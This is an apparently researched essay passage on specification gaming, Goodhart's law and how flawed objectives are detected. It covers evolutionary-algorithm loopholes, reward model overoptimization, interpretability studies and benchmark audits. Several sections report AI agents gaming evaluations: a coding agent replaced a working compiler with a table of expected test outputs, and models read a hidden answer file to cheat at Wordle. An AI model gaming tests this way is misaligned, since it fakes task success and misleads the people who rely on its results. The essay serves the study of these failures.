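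The bound is useful when someone can prove a limit on the error. Suppose a laboratory tests the earlier material, whose strength rises by x − x² when it contains a fraction x of some ingredient. The laboratory measures the gain at x = 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1, and joins the results with straight lines. If a curve's second derivative never exceeds M in size, lines between points a distance h apart miss it by at most Mh²/8. Here M = 2 and h = 0.2, so ε = 0.01, and the mixture with the highest predicted gain must be within 0.02 of the best. In fact, the predicted gain is constant at its maximum between 0.4 and 0.6, and every mixture in that range is within 0.01 of the best.

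This guarantee depends on knowing the whole range of x and how sharply the curve can bend. Nobody has comparable knowledge about every program a language model might write or every body that evolution might build. Testing a sample of candidates can't provide that knowledge, because the error on a single untested candidate could exceed the limit. Some errors have no limit at all, such as the one in Dantzig's score, which grew by the same amount with every extra gallon of vinegar. If scores and true values both run from 0 to 1, ε can't exceed 1. But an ε of 1 guarantees only that the winner is at most 2 worse than the best candidate, which is true of every candidate.

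### Goodhart's law

The general problem is widely known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

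| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for the measure also selects for its noise | A company picks the highest of three noisy estimates |
| Extremal | At extreme values, the usual relation between measure and goal breaks down | An energy formula for ordinary molecules favors atoms at a single point |
| Causal | Someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal | A teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything |
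| Adversarial | Other people with their own aims respond to the measure | People breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones, in a story that may be a legend |

Manheim and Garrabrant give two sources of extremal failures. A model may be too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a small part of a curve. Or conditions may change, as when the wind exceeds the speed a gauge was built for and the gauge reads too low. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as seemingly the easiest to overcome, by Bayesian correction, and the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* questions whether the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law, since it may be just the unavoidable error of an imperfect measure. The normal example supports this criticism, because the measure there remains a good guide however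 hard people optimize it.

How quickly errors become rarer as they get larger matters more than their average size. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that normally distributed error produces only a weak form of Goodhart's law. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, score and true value are negatively correlated among the top scores.

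For example, suppose V is still normal with variance 1, but e is at least 1 and exceeds any larger number t with probability 1/t³. This error has a variance of 0.75, less than in the normal example. A candidate's expected true value is about 1.1 if it scores 5, 0.4 if it scores 10, and 0.04 if it scores 100. True values near 100 essentially never occur, while errors near 100 occur about once in a million candidates, so a score of 100 is almost certainly due to error. The best of a million candidates usually scores above 100, but its expected true value is about the same as a random candidate's. Unlike with the loophole, there is no separate class of faulty candidates that an engineer could find and exclude.

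*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the same distinction to *reward models*, which are trained to predict which of a language model's two answers people would prefer. Developers use the reward model's scores to train the language model further, and often add a penalty to keep it close to its original behavior. If the reward model's error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can raise true usefulness without limit, but if the error is heavy-tailed, the language model can earn an arbitrarily high reward and be no more useful than it was originally. Kwa and colleagues report that errors appeared to be light-tailed in the reward models they tested, but warn that this may not be true of future sources of reward.

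### What experiments have measured

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a search widens. Human judgments were too expensive, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. A language model wrote n answers to a prompt, and the experimenters kept the one that a small reward model scored highest. As n grew, the true score, given by the large model, first rose and then fell. It followed

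R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model, and the true score peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000.

Independent, normally distributed errors could not have caused the decline in true value, because with such errors it would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues mainly suspect extremal failures, such as a reward model that learns to favor long answers and still favors them when extra length no longer helps. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A language model five times as large exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did, though the study compared only two sizes.

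More recently, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large tasks, each a whole program, from a simple file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not the tests that combined those features. A search procedure, guided by the visible tests, repeatedly asked an agent to improve its code. The paper measured exploitation as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. Longer searches did not reliably shrink this gap, and among the worst cases it often grew.

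In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can execute. It first wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it produced a 2,900-line table that stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs. The table passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the table over the genuine compiler, which a shorter search would have returned.

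Most of the gaps came from ordinary mistakes, often features that worked separately but failed together. Zhao and colleagues found deliberate exploits to be rare. Because the gap reflects incompetence as well as exploitation, the smaller gaps they found in stronger models may only mean that those models are better at making features work together. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, raised the rate of exploits from 0.6 to 13.9 percent. More capable optimizers can therefore have less need for loopholes and still, depending on their training, be more likely to use them.

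*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) found a similar mixture in language models answering hard science questions. When models couldn't solve a problem properly, weaker ones were more likely to take illegitimate shortcuts (the correlation between accuracy and this tendency was −0.86). But graders more often marked the stronger models' shortcut answers as correct. Counting shortcuts without considering how often graders accept them would therefore make the stronger models look safer than is warranted.

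The method of search may matter as well as its length. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that concentrates on regions where earlier candidates scored well. Both had the same budget to find reward function settings that would help a simulated agent learn. When the researchers re-evaluated the finalists, every one from CMA-ES scored lower than before, while every one from random search scored higher. The optimizer's curse could explain the lower scores but not the higher ones, since random search also selects for lucky scores. The researchers noticed the pattern only afterward and call it exploratory.

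Loopholes that are harder to reach are exploited less often. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five language models play the word-guessing game Wordle on a computer that also contained the answer. The answer file was hidden at six levels of difficulty, from easily accessible to encrypted and buried among many folders, and each model played 30 times at each level. The average cheating rate fell with each increase in difficulty, and two models cheated every time at the easiest level and never at the others. But 30 attempts can miss a rare behavior. A model that cheated in 1 percent of attempts would show no cheating in about three out of four sets of 30, but would almost certainly cheat at least once in 1,000 attempts.

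## How were the known flaws discovered?

The researchers who hid the Wordle answer on a computer knew which shortcut to look for. People who don't know about a flaw must first notice that something is wrong (*detection*) and then find out what in the specification allowed it (*diagnosis*). Anne Dantzig detected a problem with the vinegar diet when it made her laugh, and her husband diagnosed it by searching through his data.

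### Twenty-two cases

The 32 anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues fall into four groups, two of which are about flaws. One covers fitness functions that rewarded something the experimenter didn't want, and the other covers software or hardware bugs that evolution exposed. These two groups contain 22 cases, counting each loophole or bug separately and leaving out the second carbon result, which Lehman and colleagues don't describe.

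Three of the cases come from video games. In NERO, players place walls for evolving robots to walk around, but during development the robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb the walls. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved a player for the Atari game Q\*bert that exploited two bugs. It could lure an enemy into jumping off the platform with it, which earned points without losing a life. It could also finish the first level in a way that kept the second from starting, after which the platforms blinked and its score rose rapidly. The second bug raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million.

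Experimenters disabled a robot arm's gripper, expecting that the arm could then only push a small box around. Instead, the arm learned to hit the box so that the box forced the fingers open and ended up in their grip. A bug had disabled another arm's main motor, but that arm still reached its targets by whipping its elbow around to turn the whole robot.

The table gives what is known about the discovery of each flaw.

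| Case | What first raised suspicion | What identified the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Falling pole that counted as a jump | Scores nearly ten times higher, from extremely tall creatures | Watching the creatures |
| Program that deleted the answer files | Many perfect scores appearing suddenly | No account |
| Networks that ignored which food they saw | High scores from networks with almost no connections | Analyzing the networks |
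| Programs that stopped copying themselves in the test | Copying rates that rose when they should have stayed constant | No account |
| Programs that performed tasks only some of the time | Copying rates that kept rising after the first repair | No account |
| Aircraft brakes | Nearly perfect scores almost immediately | Tracing one simulated landing |
| Robot arm with a disabled motor | Evolution taking five times as long as before | Watching the arm |
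| Carbon atoms at one point | Physicists objecting to the result | No account |
| Piles of polyhedral rocks | An expert rejecting the layouts | No account |
| Thirteen others: falling runners, motionless tower, empty list, sleeping programs, 20-meter lens, twitching swimmers, collision bug, vibrating robots, distant opening move, wall-walking, two Q\*bert bugs, forced gripper | No account | No account |

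"No account" means that Lehman and colleagues don't say. The researchers' original papers may give more detail.

The first clue is known in nine cases, and in six of them it was an unexpected number. Researchers could notice these numbers without understanding the solution, but they needed an expectation to compare them with. Ofria had tried to block every mutation that made his programs copy themselves faster, so any rise in copying rates meant that his block had failed. Feldt thought that stopping an aircraft was a hard problem, so instant success made him suspicious. Two of the other three flaws were discovered when experts rejected a result, and the third, in the case of the neural networks, was discovered by looking inside a solution.

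In all four cases with an account of the diagnosis, somebody found the flaw by studying a solution or watching it at work. *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (Feldt, 2002) describes the aircraft brakes case. The exploit was so effective that every program in the population soon used it, which made it clear that something was wrong, but identifying the fault "required human analysis". Feldt spotted it easily once he traced the simulation of a single program. He then reviewed the rest of the simulator for similar faults before starting again.

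Four cases are a small sample, and researchers may have diagnosed some of the others without studying a solution. Ofria's first diagnosis was that his test environment always supplied the same inputs, which he could have learned from his own code without knowing what the programs did with them. Watching a solution also does not always explain it fully. The Freiburg team's videos show how the Q\*bert player gets its points, but Lehman and colleagues do not explain why the game awards them. Even the developers of another version of Q\*bert had not known about the second bug.

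Thirteen of the 22 cases have no account of how the flaw was discovered. Somebody probably noticed the twitching swimmers and wall-climbing robots by watching them. If all thirteen flaws were found that way, watching would account for more than half of the 22 discoveries, and unexpected numbers for only about a quarter.

### False alarms and harmless oddities

An implausible score doesn't always mean there is a flaw. Babak Hodjat used a multiplexer problem to test a system for evolving programs on many computers. A multiplexer forwards one of several data signals, chosen by a separate set of address signals. Evolution produced solutions that the experimenters thought had too few rules to do this correctly. They suspected an error in the fitness calculation, so they tested a solution on every possible input, and it passed every test. Testing every input is practical for a small multiplexer.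 One with three address signals and eight data signals, for example, has only 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible inputs.

The experimenters then examined the code and found that the solution needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. Exhaustive checking had settled whether the answers were right, but the tests had not varied that order. Examining the code revealed that the same rules might fail on a system that evaluated them in a different order.

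In another case, a team evolved gaits for a six-legged robot to use after damage. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, including the one in which no foot ever did. The team thought that combination was impossible, but the search found a gait for it. A video showed the robot on its back, walking on its elbows. This met the specification, and Lehman and colleagues classify it as a legitimate solution.

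People have also found limitations in their software when no score looked wrong. Some of Krcah's swimming creatures had tiny body parts with no obvious function, such as a small fin on the back. Analysis showed that the fin started as a large random block. Krcah's program could shrink a body part but never delete it, so when the block got in the way, evolution shrank it to the minimum size and moved it to where it did the least harm. Lehman and colleagues list this case under similarities to biology because the fin resembles a vestigial organ. It isn't among the 22, but it supports the claim about understanding better than most of them do, because nothing about the creature's score was suspicious.

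### A collection chosen for surprise

Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution and selected from 90 submissions to make what they call a "greatest hits" collection. A loophole that made a robot 5 percent faster than it should have been would have had little chance of inclusion, and the collection could not include flaws that nobody had noticed.

Suppose 50 flawed specifications lead to absurd solutions and another 50 lead to solutions that look normal. If researchers notice 45 of the first kind and 5 of the second, 90 percent of the known flaws will involve absurd solutions, although only half of all flaws do. Choosing the most entertaining examples would raise that figure. The collection is therefore good evidence that loopholes occur in many kinds of work, but it can't show how often they occur or what share of them somebody would find by studying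 solutions. Measuring that share requires experiments in which the experimenter already knows where the flaws are.

Even the flaws that researchers notice often go unpublished. Lehman and colleagues give several reasons. Surprise seems too subjective for a scientific paper, and the surprising result usually has little to do with the question the researchers were studying. Papers also conventionally describe only the final, successful experiments. Feldt quotes Peter Bentley, another researcher in the field, who wrote that such bugs "are never reported in any publication".

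Accounts of these flaws can also change before anyone writes them down. Feldt's own paper and the later collection give different mechanisms for the same braking fault. The order in which people noticed, suspected and understood a flaw is probably at least as easy to misremember as its mechanism.

### Eleven mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

A Google DeepMind team avoided some of these problems by logging every experiment its participants ran. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes how 11 mathematicians from American and European universities used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems they chose in combinatorics, geometry and probability. They ran more than 2,300 experiments. The team gave each of them a 45-minute introduction, interviewed them after three or four weeks, and analyzed the logs and the mathematicians' messages in a shared discussion channel.

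The participants did not expect to specify a problem correctly on the first attempt. They often described it briefly, then reviewed and corrected the evaluator that a language model wrote for them. Next they ran a short experiment, studied the results and started a modified version. One participant began work on a problem with many short runs and ended with runs lasting several days. The team calls this process *intentmaking*, because people work out what they want partly by seeing what the system does with their request.

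One change was meant to help the search make progress rather than to repair a loophole. A participant wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes as possible, a hyperplane being the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat cut through a solid. The search made no progress because the evaluator gave no credit for coming close, so the participant and a member of the team discussed rewarding five hyperplanes that cut almost all the edges. The participant warned that cutting 99 percent of the edges is very different from cutting all of them. Their solution was a large penalty for missed edges.

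A hypothetical formula shows how large the penalty must be. Let k be the number of hyperplanes and m the fraction of edges they miss, and let the optimizer minimize

score = k + w · m

If five hyperplanes miss 1 percent of the edges, they score 5 + 0.01w, where w is the penalty weight on the fraction of edges missed. Six that cut every edge score 6, which is the lower and therefore better score only if w is greater than 100. If the five miss only one edge in 1,000, w must be greater than 1,000. Participants therefore sometimes tracked a second number as a cross-check, and one asked for "the best score that has no violations".

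The mathematicians found problems by looking at the score over time, at pictures, and at the mathematical objects the programs had constructed. They rarely found them by reading the evolved programs, which were often thousands of lines long. A mathematician can see that a set of points is wrong, or that it contains a new idea, without knowing how the program found it. Some participants also knew roughly what value to expect, as Ofria and Feldt had. But a good score could mislead them at first. One participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

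The team also tried to catch loopholes before a search began. Participants could run the starting program and evaluator in a quick local test, and a language model, the "critique agent", looked for faults in the setup. Its instructions listed patterns of cheating that the AlphaEvolve team had already encountered. According to the paper, the agent was effective at finding common loopholes, but new ones still often appeared during the search. Once people understand a loophole, they can write a check for later examples that others can apply without repeating their reasoning, but a new kind of loophole still has to be discovered some other way.

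The study does not report how many loopholes the agent caught or missed, or how many of the 2,300 experiments were restarts after a loophole. It describes its automated aids as simple first versions and says evidence that they work is limited. Everyone who wrote the paper works for the company that makes AlphaEvolve, and the participants described their experience to its makers. The participants also had direct help from the development team and no strict limits on computing time, which makes repeated experiments much easier. The study is good evidence that expert users revise their problems after seeing results, but it had no comparison group to show how many flaws they would have found without studying those results.

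### Using evolution to question requirements

Feldt turned his experience with the aircraft brakes into a method for examining a specification. He originally designed his 1998 experiment to evolve varied versions of a program cheaply. Some critical systems run several versions and take a majority vote, which helps only if the versions fail in different situations. But Feldt's best programs tended to fail on the same test cases. Although no case caused all 80 programs to fail, 22 of the 10,000 cases each caused 79 to fail.

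Shared failures are bad for a voting system, but they can tell us about the task. In the 1999 paper, Feldt evolved 400 programs and ran each on the same 10,000 combinations of aircraft mass and speed. He defined the difficulty of a combination as the proportion of programs that failed on it, and mapped the results. He found three difficult areas and looked for the requirement behind each.

One group of failures involved fast, light aircraft, where the programs usually failed by slowing the pilot at more than 2.8 g, though often only slightly more. Feldt thought the programs probably weren't taking proper account of the aircraft's mass. That would matter because the average force needed to stop an aircraft with the maximum permitted energy, 263 kN, would slow a 4,000 kg aircraft at about 6.7 g.

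The fastest heavy aircraft were also difficult. If a program didn't brake hard enough at the start, it had no time left to stop them. Some programs did better with the heavy aircraft but worse with the light ones, and others did the opposite. Feldt suggested asking the client which requirement mattered more, and whether fast, light aircraft would ever use the system.

The third area consisted of regularly spaced clusters in the middle of the map. They appeared because the requirements gave the maximum force on the aircraft's hook only at certain combinations of mass and speed. The clusters lay just below those combinations, where an aircraft had the most energy for a given force limit. Feldt asked whether the client wanted this, or whether the limit should vary smoothly with mass and speed.

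No program violated the requirement that limited the force on the cable, so Feldt suggested that a weaker and cheaper cable might be enough. This suggestion needs caution because his simulator left out the stretch of the tape, which could make the real force peak higher than the simulated one.

Feldt learned about the requirements from failures shared by hundreds of mediocre programs, not from a loophole in a single brilliant one. He relied mostly on the pattern of those failures and did not work out how each program operated. He acknowledged that the pattern might reflect the limits of evolved programs rather than the problem itself. For example, his programs could not store information between calculations, and programs with memory might find other cases difficult. The task also had only two varying inputs, which made it easy to map, and a simulator already existed, which is unusual early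 in a project.

In 2002 Feldt proposed a more general tool that searches for tests in which a program behaves in new ways and shows them to the developer, who decides whether each test is valid and whether the program's behavior is correct. These answers become part of the specification. In the abstract of his thesis, reproduced in a bibliography by Langdon, Feldt similarly saw little promise in the braking work for fault-tolerant software, but saw value in it for exploring requirements and trade-offs.

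### Two audits in 2026

Benchmarks for AI systems are also specifications, since each problem combines a task with a rule for marking the answer. In 2026, audits of two well-known benchmarks found widespread faults.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. The corrected version appeared in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The website systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12.

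Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that AI systems' scores rose after the corrections, while their ranking stayed broadly the same. The rise would be expected if the faulty problems had been rejecting correct answers. Epoch AI credits a review of the problems with finding the errors, but it is unclear from the May notice whether the reviewers started from AI systems' answers.

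Answers played a clearer part in the audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real bugs. An AI system must repair each bug without seeing the tests used to check its repair. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, the set came from a 2024 review of 1,699 tasks, in which three software engineers independently checked each task for overly specific tests and unclear descriptions.

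OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, all of which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI reports that at least six engineers examined each one. Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026) reports that 82 of the audited tasks (59.4 percent) were flawed, or about 16 percent of the whole benchmark. In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests required particular function names that the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked unrelated features.

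The earlier reviewers had looked for much the same faults and still approved these tasks. Repeated failures pointed the later reviewers to these tasks, but they still had to examine each one to determine whether the model or the test was at fault. The comparison isn't controlled, because the later audit also used more reviewers per task.

An audit that starts from failures is also more likely to find tests that reject good repairs than tests that accept bad ones. If a test demands a function name the task never mentions, good repairs fail and the task is likely to end up among the 138. A test that accepts bad repairs makes the task look easy, and if o3 passed it in all 64 attempts, the task was not audited.

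## Does understanding a solution reliably expose a misposed problem?

We can't tell from the evolutionary anecdotes how often people study a solution and miss its flaw. Machine learning offers better evidence because researchers can plant a flaw in the data, show people how a model reaches its answers, and see whether they notice the flaw. The results are less encouraging than the best-known success stories.

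### A rule about asthma

One of those stories comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one set of records, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.

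The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule matched the records. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

Let D stand for death, x for a patient's recorded features and c for the care the patient received. The records show

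P(D | x) = Σ_c P(D | x, c) · P(c | x)

but a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs P(D | x, c = home). Suppose that 5 percent of asthmatics die with intensive care and that 30 percent would die at home. A model that predicts 5 percent does well on the test patients, because hospitals treated them in the same way as the patients in the training data. A corrected model that predicts 30 percent does worse on that test, although it is the one a doctor needs.

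The project rejected the neural networks and went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but changing a single weight corrected it. The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned the asthma pattern because a cruder method had learned it from the same data. Nobody had found it by looking inside the networks. The researchers knew ways to remove the pattern, such as retraining without asthmatics, but worried about other dangerous patterns they couldn't see.

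That worry turned out to be reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to records of 14,199 patients from the project with a more flexible kind of readable model:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σⱼ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of features. A doctor can inspect these 56 graphs one at a time and delete or redraw any that look wrong. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with two similar ones. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death, probably because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, says that the rules of the 1990s had missed the patterns for chest pain and heart disease.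 Reading those rules had exposed the asthma problem, but similar problems went unnoticed for about twenty years.

Opaque models had no advantage in the later comparison:

| Model | Readable? | AUC on 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | Yes | 0.858 |

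The model with the best score contained the asthma error, and the researchers could see it. A high score on this test therefore did not show that a model was safe, whether or not people could interpret the model.

### A tag in the corner of the picture

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language, was responding to subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Machine-learning researchers now use his name for models that succeed by relying on an unintended cue.

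Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They compared a neural network with an older type of image classifier, and both recognized horses very accurately. For each decision, the researchers produced a heatmap by a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It divides the classifier's output f(x) among the pixels of the image, so that the relevance scores Rₚ add up to the output:

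Σₚ Rₚ = f(x)

The neural network's heatmaps highlighted horses and riders, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Nobody had noticed these tags in the data before. The researchers edited pictures to confirm that the older classifier relied on the tags. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened its classification of a picture as "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classification from "car" to "horse".

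The neural network also used a shortcut, which was harder to find. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded non-square ones at the edges. In airplane images the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an airplane. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 object categories by eye without noticing this. They found the shortcut only when a program grouped heatmaps with similar patterns and one group stood out.

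A person who looks at a few examples can easily miss a shortcut that the model uses only sometimes. If a tag appears in one horse picture in five, there is about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten random horse pictures include no tag. If it appears in one in 100, the chance is about 90 percent. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) addresses this problem by summarizing heatmaps across many images in a table, and reports detecting shortcuts that affect only a small fraction of the images.

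### Why a mechanism can show what a test misses

A test shows how a solution behaves on the inputs somebody chose. Its mechanism can settle how it behaves on all of them. The evolved networks that learned to alternate between eating and refusing are a simple example. Lehman and colleagues explain that the experiment was about catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old knowledge when it learns something new. Anyone who saw only the high scores could have taken them as evidence about memory. But suppose a network has no connection from its sensors to its output except the one that reports the last reward, r. Its response to an object x then has the form

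response = g(r)

Since x does not appear on the right-hand side, the network can't be telling objects apart, however many tests it passes. Someone who realizes this will ask how it chooses correctly, and can then easily trace the answer to the order in which the objects arrive. A tester could have caught the fault by shuffling the objects, but would first have needed a reason to do so.

This kind of reasoning is only as reliable as the diagram it starts from. Some cells in Thompson's tone discriminator had no path to the output on the circuit diagram either, but the circuit needed them.

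Mathematicians use proofs in a similar way. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), the philosopher Imre Lakatos used an imaginary classroom to retell the history of the formula V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid shape with flat faces. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. Augustin-Louis Cauchy's proof removes one face and stretches the rest flat, as if it were a rubber sheet. It then cuts the flat network into triangles and removes them one by one, and neither step changes V − E + F. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and restoring the missing face makes 2.

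A cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside it breaks Euler's formula, because V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. One could declare that hollow cubes don't count, much as Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food. Lakatos preferred to go through the proof and find the step that fails. After one outer face is removed, the inner surface is still a separate piece, so the whole surface can't be stretched into a single flat sheet. This suggests a better statement, that the formula applies to any solid whose surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed. The new condition also excludes solids shaped like picture frames, which a ban on hollow cubes would miss.

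In this example, a counterexample rather than the proof revealed the problem, and the proof then helped to locate the missing condition. The same happened in Lakatos's other main case. In 1821 Cauchy published a proof that a convergent sum of continuous functions is continuous, although some sums of sine waves have jumps. Philipp Seidel examined the proof in 1847 and found an unstated assumption, close to what mathematicians now call uniform convergence.

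Donald Schön, who studied how professionals work, described a looser version of this process in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983). He distinguished solving a problem from setting it, which includes deciding what to achieve and what to pay attention to. In one of his cases, an architecture student can't fit her design for a school to a sloping site. Her teacher starts from a different geometry and sketches what would follow. The sketches have unplanned consequences, some of them welcome, that change what the two want from the building. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve revised their problems in much the same way. Schön's observations show that people can learn their goal from a half-finished solution, but he had no comparison group to show how often they fail to.

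### Looking for a shortcut nobody has mentioned

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately built flawed models by adding an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images of one category. They classed a model as flawed if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85 percent of them into that category, and as sound if it moved less than 10 percent.

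They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to judge models that identified dog breeds. Some participants received a warning about possible irrelevant signals and others did not. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. Participants rated whether they would recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

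| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for participants who didn't know what to look for. However, among people who had no warning, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV results gave the flawed model a median rating one point below the sound one, while those who saw only predictions gave both models the same median rating. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but a rating of 3 would not stop a hospital from using a faulty model.

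A separate comparison of the explanations helps account for this. A heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image, so someone who examines only untagged images is unlikely to discover that the model relies on tags. The heatmaps also often highlighted the tag when the model wasn't using it. They were unreliable with the blurred background even when the researchers knew what to look for.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common measure for comparing explanation methods. People can notice a flaw only if there is a measurable difference between explanations, and even then they may overlook it. Bad explanations can also do harm. In an experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), people who saw uninformative heatmaps predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately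 than people who saw none.

### One bedroom and three bathrooms

The participants in the dog-breed study saw summaries of a complicated model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better with a model simple enough to show in full. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance.

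Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature. The first experiment divided 1,250 participants into five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features, and saw either the amounts or only the resulting price. The researchers built the two-feature and eight-feature versions to make the same predictions for nearly all of the apartments. The fifth group had no model.

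Participants who saw the full two-feature model predicted its output best, so in one sense they understood it best. The final apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, tested whether participants could catch an error. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than those who couldn't. The second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

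In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the first two. The fourth experiment showed some participants a note pointing out apartments with peculiar layouts. Among those who saw the note, the difference between visible and hidden models essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible model's extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. The flaw was visible, but to notice it, participants had to think about an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom while looking at the $350,000.

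The participants were members of the public estimating prices for a small payment, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. A doctor who audits a pneumonia model has a different task and far more relevant knowledge. Even so, being able to predict a model's answer did not make people in these experiments better at recognizing a bad one.

People may also treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites evidence for this and recommends making users answer questions such as why a recommendation might be wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people an AI model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on 46 questions the model had answered correctly. On 76 questions it had answered wrongly, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.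 Having people answer parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers avoided this imbalance, but on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, their accuracy was 25.1 points lower than that of people who had seen its answers.

### AI systems as inspectors

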